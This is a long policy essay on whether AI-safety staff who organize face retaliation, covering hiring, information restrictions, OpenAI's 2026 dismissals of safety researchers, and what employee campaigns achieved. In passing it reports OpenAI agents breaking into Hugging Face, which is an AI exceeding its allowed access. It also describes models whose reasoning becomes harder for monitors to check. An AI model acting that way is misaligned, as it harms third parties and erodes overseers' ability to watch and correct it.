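A company could investigate its own hiring fairly easily. For each applicant to a safety job, it would need to record any visible ties to the safety community, who referred the person, how far the application got and why it ended. It would also need someone who couldn't see those ties to score the applicant's qualifications. If staff then organized, and applicants with ties began to get interviews less often than equally qualified applicants without them, that would be evidence of spillover. The evidence would be stronger if nothing similar happened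 at a competitor whose staff had not organized.

Outsiders almost never see such records, and they can't easily run an experiment instead. Economists compared large American employers by sending 83,000 fictitious applications for 11,000 entry-level jobs, according to Michigan Public (2024). But nobody could invent thousands of alignment researchers, with publications and former colleagues, who would convince interviewers who already know much of the field. In related work, the economist Patrick Kline and his coauthors found that illegal discrimination against Black applicants was concentrated at a select group of large companies. An average for all AI companies could likewise hide one that screens heavily.

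AI companies hire too few safety staff for data on real hires to fill the gap. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Suppose a company hires 40 safety staff a year, and the number who come from the safety community falls from 20 to 14 after a petition. Even if the company had changed nothing, a change at least that large, up or down, would happen by chance about one time in five.

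Affiliation is also hard to record. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a key early figure in effective altruism who now denies any link to it. If applicants are dropping the label too, an outsider could mistake a change in their résumés for a change in hiring. People from the safety community may also stop applying. Some have argued that the movement's career services shouldn't advertise OpenAI jobs at all, and others may have decided not to apply after the dismissals.

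Career advisers and fellowship programs are probably the best placed to detect screening from outside the companies, because they know many applicants and stay in touch with them. With the applicants' permission, they could record where each person applies and how far the application gets, starting before the next campaign. They would need to combine their records to have enough applicants. If interview rates fell after the campaign at the company where staff had organized but held steady elsewhere, that would be much better evidence of screening than a rejected candidate's guess.

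## Check for restrictions on what staff can know

A company can keep its safety staff and continue hiring from the safety community, but still reduce these people's influence by telling them less, because they can't object to a training plan or test result they don't know about. When they find out also matters. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was writing about outside testers, but an employee who first sees a model just before its release has the same difficulty, and by then the company has already paid for the training.

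### From a leak to a missed danger

People who advise against organizing fear that if employees leak a document or use it in a campaign, managers will let fewer people open such documents. They worry that a later problem would then go unnoticed because nobody who would have recognized it could see the evidence.

How much the last step matters depends on who keeps access. Suppose 200 employees can read a training plan and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw. The chance that at least one notices is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the company cuts the readers to 20 similar people, that chance falls to 18%. But if the 20 are specialists who each have a 10% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company can restrict a document heavily without losing much oversight if the people most likely to notice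 flaws can still read it.

Someone who notices a flaw also needs colleagues who know enough to support her, but compartmentalization may forbid her to show them the document if their work doesn't require it. Compartmentalization also makes leaks easier to trace. If only a dozen people could open a file, all of them become suspects when it leaks, so a cautious employee may stop asking for files she doesn't strictly need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI reportedly gives published news stories to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email, and the system suggests who had access to the leaked information. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

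### Google's documents and meetings

For most of its history, Google let employees read nearly all its internal documents, including strategic plans and candid project reviews. *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) describes how activists searched these documents for controversial projects and told their colleagues what they found. Some called this "internal journalism". The campaigns against Google's work for the Pentagon and on a censored search engine for China depended on it.

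According to NDTV, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, reminded staff in May 2019 and again that November of a policy that limited some documents to people who needed them for their work. Google decided which documents the policy covered. One employee said the policy would have made it much harder to organize the Maven campaign and the walkout (Fox News' *Google exec's email is viewed as a scare tactic*). Cotton (2019) reported that Google also revoked thousands of contractors' access to internal documents that year.

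In November Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the weekly all-staff meetings to one a month and limited them to products and business strategy. He blamed "a coordinated effort" to leak the conversations, but also said that employees wanted different things from the meetings and that only 25% still watched, down from 80% a decade earlier (Fox Business' *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*).

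Google also had innocent reasons for the document rules. Walker said that a company of more than 100,000 people could not give everyone the full context on everything, and Google's cloud customers expected discretion. The policy dated from 2007, according to Boing Boing, although Google had since updated it. But Gallagher and Bergen also report that the protests inspired new restrictions, because executives wanted to take away the activists' tools. Organizing was probably one of several causes.

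The restrictions also affected people who had taken no part in the activism. One employee complained on an internal message board about having to vote on petitions when people wanted to focus on their jobs, but the new limits applied equally to such employees. Others said they were afraid to open other teams' documents in case Google later disciplined them, a fear the company called unfounded. This is better evidence of spillover than anything in Google's treatment of individual organizers, but it affected Google's staff in general, not a group that managers had singled out for its beliefs.

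### Facebook's integrity groups

Facebook's integrity staff, who worked against problems such as hate speech and election interference, had jobs much closer to those of AI safety staff. One of them, Frances Haugen, quit in 2021 and shared thousands of internal documents with journalists, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. That October, Facebook told employees it would restrict who could see internal discussions of platform safety and election integrity (Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*). The engineering director who announced the change blamed an increase in "Integrity-related leaks", The Independent reported.

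The company, which renamed itself Meta that month, kept a list of just over 6,000 integrity employees, plus people in related departments, who could join the closed groups automatically. Everyone else had to apply. Several employees pointed out that the restriction would not have stopped Haugen, because she would have been on the list (Heath (2021), in *Meta goes into lockdown*).

Integrity staff kept most of their access, but many colleagues could no longer see their work. A senior engineer warned that other teams already understood integrity problems poorly and would now understand them less. Executives also slowed the circulation of integrity researchers' reports, even within private groups, and more managers had to approve projects before work began. Ten of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research conference went through a second, stricter review. Shortly before the event,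 the company withdrew two talks, including one on how researchers can cope when their employer keeps getting bad press.

An AI company could similarly let safety staff see every test result while making it harder for them to share the results with the engineers building the next model.

Meta attributed the restrictions to its growth rather than to Haugen. Its workforce had grown from 17,000 at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000, and Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, argued that employees were now less likely to come across anything useful by chance. He said the change was not a response to a specific leak, but Heath concluded that the scandals had accelerated it. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, called the restrictions prudent but still expected them to lead to worse decisions.

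Haugen acted alone, so her case is evidence about leaks rather than petitions. A leak gives managers a direct reason to restrict documents, but a petition does so only if its organizers used restricted documents or managers expect the signers to leak.

### Compartments at OpenAI and embargoes at DeepMind

OpenAI began compartmentalizing information well before the disputes of 2026. According to The Decoder, employees could discuss o1, then in development under the code name Strawberry, only with colleagues cleared for the project. This practice, called "tenting", also separated teams' code and data (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

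OpenAI began to tighten security in 2024 and sped up the effort after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to build competing ones. OpenAI also vetted staff more closely, but told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach (City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*).

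The measures suggest that OpenAI was mainly worried about spies and rivals. For example, it kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, which protects a model from theft but doesn't prevent employees from signing a petition. The starting date is also consistent with a reaction to leaks or staff protest. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, and in June some employees signed the public letter about confidentiality agreements. None of these accounts reports that safety staff lost more access than other researchers.

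Some employees had wanted tighter security. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), staff raised concerns internally even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in a 2023 memo. A researcher who fears that a foreign government will steal a dangerous model can't reasonably treat every restriction on access as retaliation.

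Google DeepMind restricted what its researchers could publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and two people said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). The reported aim was to stay ahead of competitors (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025)). Such rules don't limit what employees can see, but outsiders may take longer to learn enough to support an employee's objection.

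Secrecy can also drive researchers away. DeepMind lost more staff to competitors around the time it tightened these rules, and 25% of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic (Fortune (2026)). Pay and other grievances could also explain the departures, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

### Outside evaluators and the staff who talk to them

OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026)). It did this to contain its models, but such controls can also slow down the people who study them.

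OpenAI's rules on contact with outside evaluators are more relevant to organizing. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". By September 22, before it dismissed the three safety researchers, OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors. These included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

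The evaluators gained a lot. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). By comparison, METR and Redwood had six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

But the evaluators did not get the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before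 any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for such programs exist yet.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The requirement may keep Apollo from publishing employees' mistakes, but it also gives management some control over evidence that comes only from staff.

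These terms make it harder for insiders to raise concerns quietly with outside groups. Suppose a researcher wants to tell Apollo in confidence that an internal test was too easy. Unless she is on the approved list, OpenAI will learn about the conversation early. If she bypasses the rule, she may have no legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, said California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns internally, but not those who go to private third parties (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

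The three dismissed researchers said OpenAI was still writing its rules on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders in ways that were normal a month earlier, and they asked OpenAI to say what it allowed (Korbak and colleagues). The November terms are clearer, at least for the new assessors, and give approved employees a safe way to talk to those assessors. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a concern that reaches an evaluator may go beyond the chief executive.

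In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, and several of its employees publicly supported Jacob Coxon the same month. That promise is weak evidence of what its own staff can see. The number of employees who receive the complete Risk Reports would be a better indicator, because it could fall a long way before reaching the policy's minimum of 200.

### Tests of a company's motive

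A company may restrict information because it fears spies, competitors or its own staff. It may also do so because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. American law restricts how a listed company shares market-moving news with selected investors, and forbids insiders from trading on it. These rules are a good reason to limit who knows about revenue or launch dates, but a poor reason to keep test results from the people who assess risks, especially since companies must tell investors about material risks.

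Each motive should produce a different pattern:

| Motive | When access narrows | Who loses most | Treatment of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | After a theft or warning, or before a more capable model | Anyone who can reach code or model files without needing them | Admitted after security checks, often on company devices |
| Competition | After a rival catches up, or before a launch | Staff outside the project, and outside readers of research | Admitted if they protect trade secrets |
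| Stock listing | In the months around the sale of shares | Staff with no need for financial or launch plans | Little change in access, more control over publication |
| Backlash | After a petition, protest or critical resignation | Safety staff and people with outside ties | Kept out, or kept away from employees who might criticize the company |

The most useful test is to compare safety staff with other researchers. Suppose that after a petition, the share of projects that safety staff can open falls from 80% to 50%, while the share for other researchers falls from 70% to 45%. Other researchers lost 25 points, so only 5 of the 30 points that safety staff lost need a separate explanation, such as punishment. The comparison should include researchers whose work is equally sensitive, since safety staff may handle more dangerous material than most colleagues.

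An insider who keeps a dated log of her advice could also collect some of this evidence. Before any campaign, she would need to note which meetings each team can attend, which categories of documents it can read, how long access requests take, and what reason managers give when they refuse.

By these tests, OpenAI's tenting looks mostly like a response to espionage and competition. The limits on contact with evaluators look more like backlash, because they apply to conversations as well as files and came within weeks of the dismissals. But OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information, not of organizing, so the limits may reflect fear of leaks rather than anger about petitions. The limits also came with a real increase in outsiders' access, which a company trying to hide its problems would have little reason to grant.

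Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. If OpenAI then lets more employees speak freely to evaluators, the November limits will look like caution in a new program. If it gives evaluators access to more systems but approves fewer employees to talk to them, distrust of its own staff will be the more likely explanation.

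## Check for sidelining and firing: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Outsiders can see a dismissal far more easily than a rejected application or a closed file, but they may still not be able to tell why it happened. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 have each explained the decision in public. They disagree about the motive but agree on more of the facts than the tone of their statements suggests.

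On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. Nolan noted a few days later that nobody had disclosed what the information was or which group had received it, although Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers kept silent for a week.

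On October 8 they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They defended their conduct and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to protect its ability to monitor its models, and to spell out how staff may work with outside groups. NPR reported that a research leader had answered these requests in a memo to staff on October 7, so the company had evidently seen them before the letter was published. On October 9 OpenAI defended the dismissals on X.

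The request about monitoring concerns a technical problem the three had worked on for years. Many AI models write out their reasoning as text before they act, and a monitor can check that text for signs of misbehavior. Some ways of building and training models make the text less informative or remove it entirely. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

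### The reasons each researcher reports

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. Forlini reported that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he got was "the way I communicated with METR", the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI gave him no examples or dates and put nothing in writing.

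He replies that talking to METR was his job, since he was the company's technical contact for the investigation. Korbak and colleagues add in their letter that OpenAI had never been through such an investigation, and that he made every effort to follow the policies it had at the time. According to CNN's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers say they were pushed out over ‘suspicious’ circumstances* (2026), he suspects that the company really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

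Balesni says OpenAI gave him a similar reason in his exit call, telling him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies doing. He had been working on commitments by several AI companies to keep their models monitorable, and negotiating such commitments requires talking to outsiders. He says he coordinated the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

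Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email, a reason that has nothing to do with outside groups. By her account, she had received that access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says the executive's messages appeared unlabeled among her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

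The three also deny being the source of a September 1 article in The Information, a technology news site, about the technique behind Astra and whether it made the model harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That argument is reasonable, although people who leak sometimes misjudge the consequences. The three had also heard a rumor that they had shared a board-level memo, and they say OpenAI never raised the rumor with them.

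### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has consistently said that it dismissed the three for how they handled information. In a public statement, reproduced in part in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company referred to "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told CNN that the conduct was not a legally protected disclosure.

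OpenAI also denied the motive that the researchers suspect, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. In the October 7 memo, the research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and "strongly" agreed with the three that working with outside safety groups is important.

Several facts make this account credible. The three handled some of OpenAI's most sensitive material, and two of them regularly discussed related work with outsiders. Talks with rival companies about which kinds of model to avoid could easily reveal what OpenAI was building. Their main worry was also acceptable at the company, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called this kind of monitoring "fragile" and warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor. One leak investigation could also uncover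 separate breaches by three people who worked closely together, which would explain why OpenAI dismissed them all in the same week.

OpenAI has not described any breach, however. It may have good reasons to say little in public, such as protecting former employees' privacy, keeping the information secret and avoiding a lawsuit. But if Korbak's account is right, the company also told him nothing specific in private, and neither privacy nor secrecy is a good reason for that. Balesni has invited the company to write to the researchers directly with its concerns, but predicted that it would not.

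Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni spoke often with outsiders, or that Wang opened an executive's message. They disagree mainly about whether the three had permission. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say it was writing its rules on outside contact during the investigation. Dated copies of those rules would do much to show who is right, at least about Korbak.

### What ties the case to organizing

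The researchers had some connection to organized efforts. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* adopted in July. Balesni's work on commitments between companies could have restricted what OpenAI could build, and an executive might well have resented that. But Balesni describes it as a project that senior leaders knew about and, he believed, supported, which makes it closer to an official assignment than to a campaign against them.

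The letter is a weak explanation for the dismissals. OpenAI had endorsed its aim and Pachocki had signed it, so supplying a word for it hardly defied the company. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed. Even if all three researchers were among them, OpenAI dismissed fewer than 1% of the signers. No report up to early December describes OpenAI punishing any other employee for signing. Some could have lost a project or a promotion without the public hearing of it, but a policy of dismissing signers would have been hard to hide.

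The timing fits an investigation into leaks better than a response to the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared about nine weeks before the dismissals. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack followed in late August, and The Information's article appeared only a month before the dismissals. OpenAI also had more obvious candidates if it wanted to make an example of organizers, such as the employees who had openly criticized Greg Brockman's political donations.

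Organizing could still have contributed. After a summer of letters, donations and public criticism, executives may have started to see safety staff with outside friends as a bloc, and may have judged these three more harshly than they would have a year earlier. No public evidence shows that this happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in 2024, which suggests that OpenAI was already strict about outside contacts before that summer.

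If the researchers are right that the dismissals were retaliation, Korbak would have lost his job for raising concerns internally and doing work the company had assigned him, which is what a quiet insider does. That would weaken the argument for working quietly, because discretion would not have protected him. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals were mainly about the handling of secrets. Neither version gives much support to the claim that petitions provoke dismissals.

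The dismissals may also lead employees to organize. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues would not be the last to go "unless the employees take a stand now". If employees do organize, anyone who later compares their influence before and after the campaign will have to consider that some of the distrust preceded it.

### The effect on colleagues

Balesni said former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to outside groups. Wang said people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumors meant to discredit the three. Both accounts are secondhand and come from people in a dispute with the company. But employees who are afraid to speak will not usually confirm that to a reporter, so the lack of public confirmation proves little.

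The fear doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were fair. An employee who knows only that OpenAI dismissed the main contact for METR over how he communicated can't tell which of her own messages might get her dismissed, so her safest course is to send fewer. This is a form of spillover, because it makes people who did nothing wrong less useful, but the likely cause is uncertainty about the rules on outside contact. OpenAI could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing examples of what staff may share and with whom, without discussing the three cases.

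The company could measure the effect by counting how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators, and how many concerns they filed internally, in the months before and after October 1. A drop in both would suggest that staff had become afraid to voice ordinary disagreement as well as to talk to outsiders.

### Lawmakers and the law

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals outrageous. He wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and said he would send the company a demand for transparency. Other officials were already investigating OpenAI that week. California's attorney general issued a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries concern the behavior of AI systems and the companies' precautions, so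 they are not evidence that the dismissals caused OpenAI legal trouble.

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who had pointed out that the law doesn't protect disclosures to private groups, was more cautious than Casar. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but he declined to judge whether OpenAI had acted acceptably until more was known about what the three had shared and with whom. He wrote this before the three published their letter.

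OpenAI's claim that the conduct fell outside legally protected disclosures matches the distinction Bullock drew. The claim may well be correct, but OpenAI's staff are asking a broader question. Suppose a researcher warns her managers about a model and also discusses it with an outside evaluator. California law might protect the warning but not the discussion. A manager angry about the warning could then fire her over the discussion and accurately say he was enforcing the rules.

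This makes ordinary contact with outside groups riskier for safety staff than it seems. Even when the contact is part of their job, they may have little legal protection if the company later decides they went too far. A manager's written instruction naming the outside group and the kind of material to discuss would be much better evidence than a general understanding that senior people approve.

### METR's access after the dismissals

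The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators far less access. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI said on October 9 that it was still committed to bringing in evaluators, and it included METR in its November program.

The worst of the researchers' fears has not come true, since OpenAI plans two assessments with METR. The first will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, records of what the model did, and OpenAI's monitoring records. In the second, METR would test the company's monitoring systems, as it had already done once that year, but the two have reached only a preliminary agreement on this assessment.

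Their fear of narrower access was more accurate, since the program fell short of what Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx also told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the program as a way to meet the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's promise.

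It is hard to know how much the dismissals affected any of this. OpenAI might have offered the same terms without them, because Altman's promise was sweeping and the company had to protect its secrets. The researchers' letter may even have helped METR, since they had publicly predicted that OpenAI would drop it, and doing so soon afterward would have looked like a confession. Public commitments probably protected METR better than any employee could have, and they did so after OpenAI had removed METR's main contact.

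### An executive who opposed a new feature

Another OpenAI dismissal became public in February 2026. KFGO, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the company fired a top safety executive after she opposed the upcoming release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male coworker on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false".

The order of events is suspicious, but executives often oppose product plans, and most people who leave a company have recently disagreed with someone there. It would help to know when the coworker complained, who investigated, and whether the executive's objections to the feature had become a nuisance before or after the complaint. If the complaint came first, retaliation is less likely, though managers could still have treated the executive more harshly than they would have treated a supporter of the feature.

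As in the October dismissals, OpenAI gave a reason unconnected with safety, and nothing public suggests that she had organized anyone. If OpenAI dismissed her over the feature, seniority and quiet internal argument did not protect her, and a petition would have exposed her to a danger she already faced. If she did discriminate against a colleague, the case is irrelevant to both arguments about organizing. Either way, it can't count as an example of backlash against organized pressure.

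### The Anthropic staff who backed Jacob Coxon

The Anthropic employees who publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warnings after he resigned in September 2026 took a more visible risk than the OpenAI researchers had. They criticized the industry, and in some cases their employer, under their own names while the press was paying close attention. No report up to early December describes Anthropic dismissing or demoting any of them.

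This is encouraging for people who favor speaking up, but Anthropic had unusually strong reasons not to retaliate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had largely agreed with Coxon, so punishing employees for endorsing Coxon would have made little sense. It would also have damaged the company's reputation with the researchers it most wants to hire. The supporters included senior people, such as Evan Hubinger, whom Anthropic could not easily replace. A junior employee at a company whose chief executive had dismissed Coxon's fears might have fared worse.

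The supporters made no joint demand either. They expressed agreement with a former colleague, which is easier for management to tolerate than a petition to postpone a model. Management could also still retaliate in slower ways, such as excluding these employees from assessments of new models, denying their teams the computing power they ask for, or no longer consulting them before a release. Anthropic's staff will notice such changes long before the public does.

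The two companies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the cases suggest that private work with outsiders may be riskier for employees than public statements. Korbak and Balesni lost their positions after such work, while the Coxon supporters and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who gave their opinions publicly, kept theirs as far as anyone has reported. A public opinion can embarrass a company but rarely breaks a rule on confidential information, whereas private work with an evaluator can break one even when the employee means well, particularly if the company is still writing the rule.

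This reverses the usual view that a private conversation is safer than a public letter. The evidence comes from only a handful of people, so it doesn't deserve much weight yet. But an employee choosing between the two should at least consider what information each would require her to reveal.

### Evidence that would separate retaliation from enforcement

A dismissal can be both retaliation and enforcement of the rules, as when an employee has broken a rule and her manager is glad of the excuse to fire her. In *Wright Line* (1980), the National Labor Relations Board held that once there is evidence that protected organizing contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. The OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR may not qualify for that protection, but it is still right to ask whether the company would have dismissed someone who did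 the same things and had never raised a concern.

The best evidence would be a record of how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules about as seriously. Suppose that 50 employees did so in a year, that ten of them were outspoken about safety, and that the company dismissed three of those ten but only one of the other 40. A random choice of four employees from the 50 would include three or more outspoken ones only about 2% of the time. This would be strong evidence that outspokenness mattered, provided that the breaches were comparable.

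Even this comparison could mislead if investigators looked harder at some people than at others. Suppose that 5% of all employees have broken a rule on sensitive information, and that investigators search only the files of 60 outspoken ones. They should expect to find about three offenders, all outspoken. The company could then truthfully say that it had dismissed people only for breaking its rules. So it matters what started the investigation at OpenAI and whose files it covered. It would look like ordinary enforcement if it began with everyone who had access to the leaked material, but not if it began with these three people before anyone had evidence against them.

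It also matters whether the three were warned before they were fired. OpenAI says they broke its policies more than once. If managers discovered the first breach when it happened, one would expect a warning before the second, like the one Aschenbrenner says he received in 2023. If they discovered all the breaches together, the lack of a warning means much less. A serious leak could justify dismissal without a warning, but it is harder to see why an accidental click on an email would, if Wang reported it as quickly as she says.

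Her case may be the easiest to settle. The IT department should have records of her requests to remove the access, and the mail system should show how many of the executive's messages she opened and when. If she opened one message and promptly reported the access, OpenAI would need a further reason to justify dismissing her. Her explanation would not be credible if she opened dozens over several weeks. For Korbak and Balesni, a reviewer would compare what they sent to outsiders with the rules in force that day and the approvals their managers had given.

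Private messages among executives could reveal the motive more directly. Google's Project Vivian came to light only through a legal case, and no similar record has emerged from OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could ask an outside lawyer to read the investigation file and related messages, then publish a conclusion without disclosing the secrets. The lawyer would also need the power to question the three and the people who dismissed them, because the file will contain only what the company's investigators chose to record.

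## Count what organized staff have won at AI companies

The risks safety staff take by organizing have to be weighed against what organizing has won. Since 2024, employees have pressed AI companies over exit agreements, military contracts, political donations and the pace of development, and OpenAI in particular has moved toward several of their demands. But the companies often faced similar pressure from journalists, lawmakers and embarrassing accidents, so a campaign may have had little to do with the change that followed it.

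### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 Vox revealed agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. The news angered staff at a bad time for management. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had just resigned, and that a policy researcher, Gretchen Krueger, soon announced she was leaving too and suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions. Within days Sam Altman promised to change the paperwork.

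Nobody has published a count of the employees who complained internally, and no petition is known. Press coverage was probably decisive, since OpenAI had used the agreements for years and gave them up almost as soon as the public heard of them. But Vox's reporting relied on people who had been through the process. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose his equity.

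Kokotajlo then helped organize a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on June 4. Its 13 signers asked AI companies to stop barring criticism about risks and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

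The letter can't have won the change to the exit agreements, because OpenAI had already promised it. OpenAI also set up a hotline for anonymous complaints, according to Platformer, but it is unclear whether the letter influenced that decision. A lack of detail weakened the signers' case. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers said confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more.

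Part of the letter's second demand later became law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious risks internally. Legislators had other reasons to pass it, so the letter was at most part of the cause.

Most of the signers had little access to lose. Eight had already left their companies, and the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Only Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed openly as a current employee. He was still there two years later, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But he had said in 2024 that he had nothing to warn about at his own company, so Google had little reason to punish him.

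### The letters about Pentagon contracts

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were also negotiating with the Pentagon, and employees of both companies responded with a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that urged their employers to resist the same pressure.

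Lee (2026) reported that 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by February 27. Those 176 were about one in a thousand of Google's roughly 187,000 employees. The organizers checked that signers were real employees but let them stay anonymous. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

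The letter failed in its main aim. OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected, and Google did the same in late April despite another letter from its own staff. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing, so other companies could see that they might be penalized if they refused too.

Researchers may have had more effect inside Anthropic. Curi reports that they complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's leaders had already refused the original terms, so the researchers were defending management's public position, which is much easier than persuading a company to give up a contract it wants.

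No report describes Google or OpenAI punishing anyone for signing the February letter. Some people signed anonymously, which protected them but also kept executives from knowing whether their most valuable researchers had signed.

### Greg Brockman's second gift

The super PAC Leading the Future supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who want stricter regulation. It said Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity.

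On June 1, 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post about the company's politics for employees, according to Lovely. OpenAI said in the post that no outside political group spoke for it. Employees argued on Slack for ten days against the company's ties to Leading the Future. Brockman then wrote to them that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had no plans to give more "at this time".

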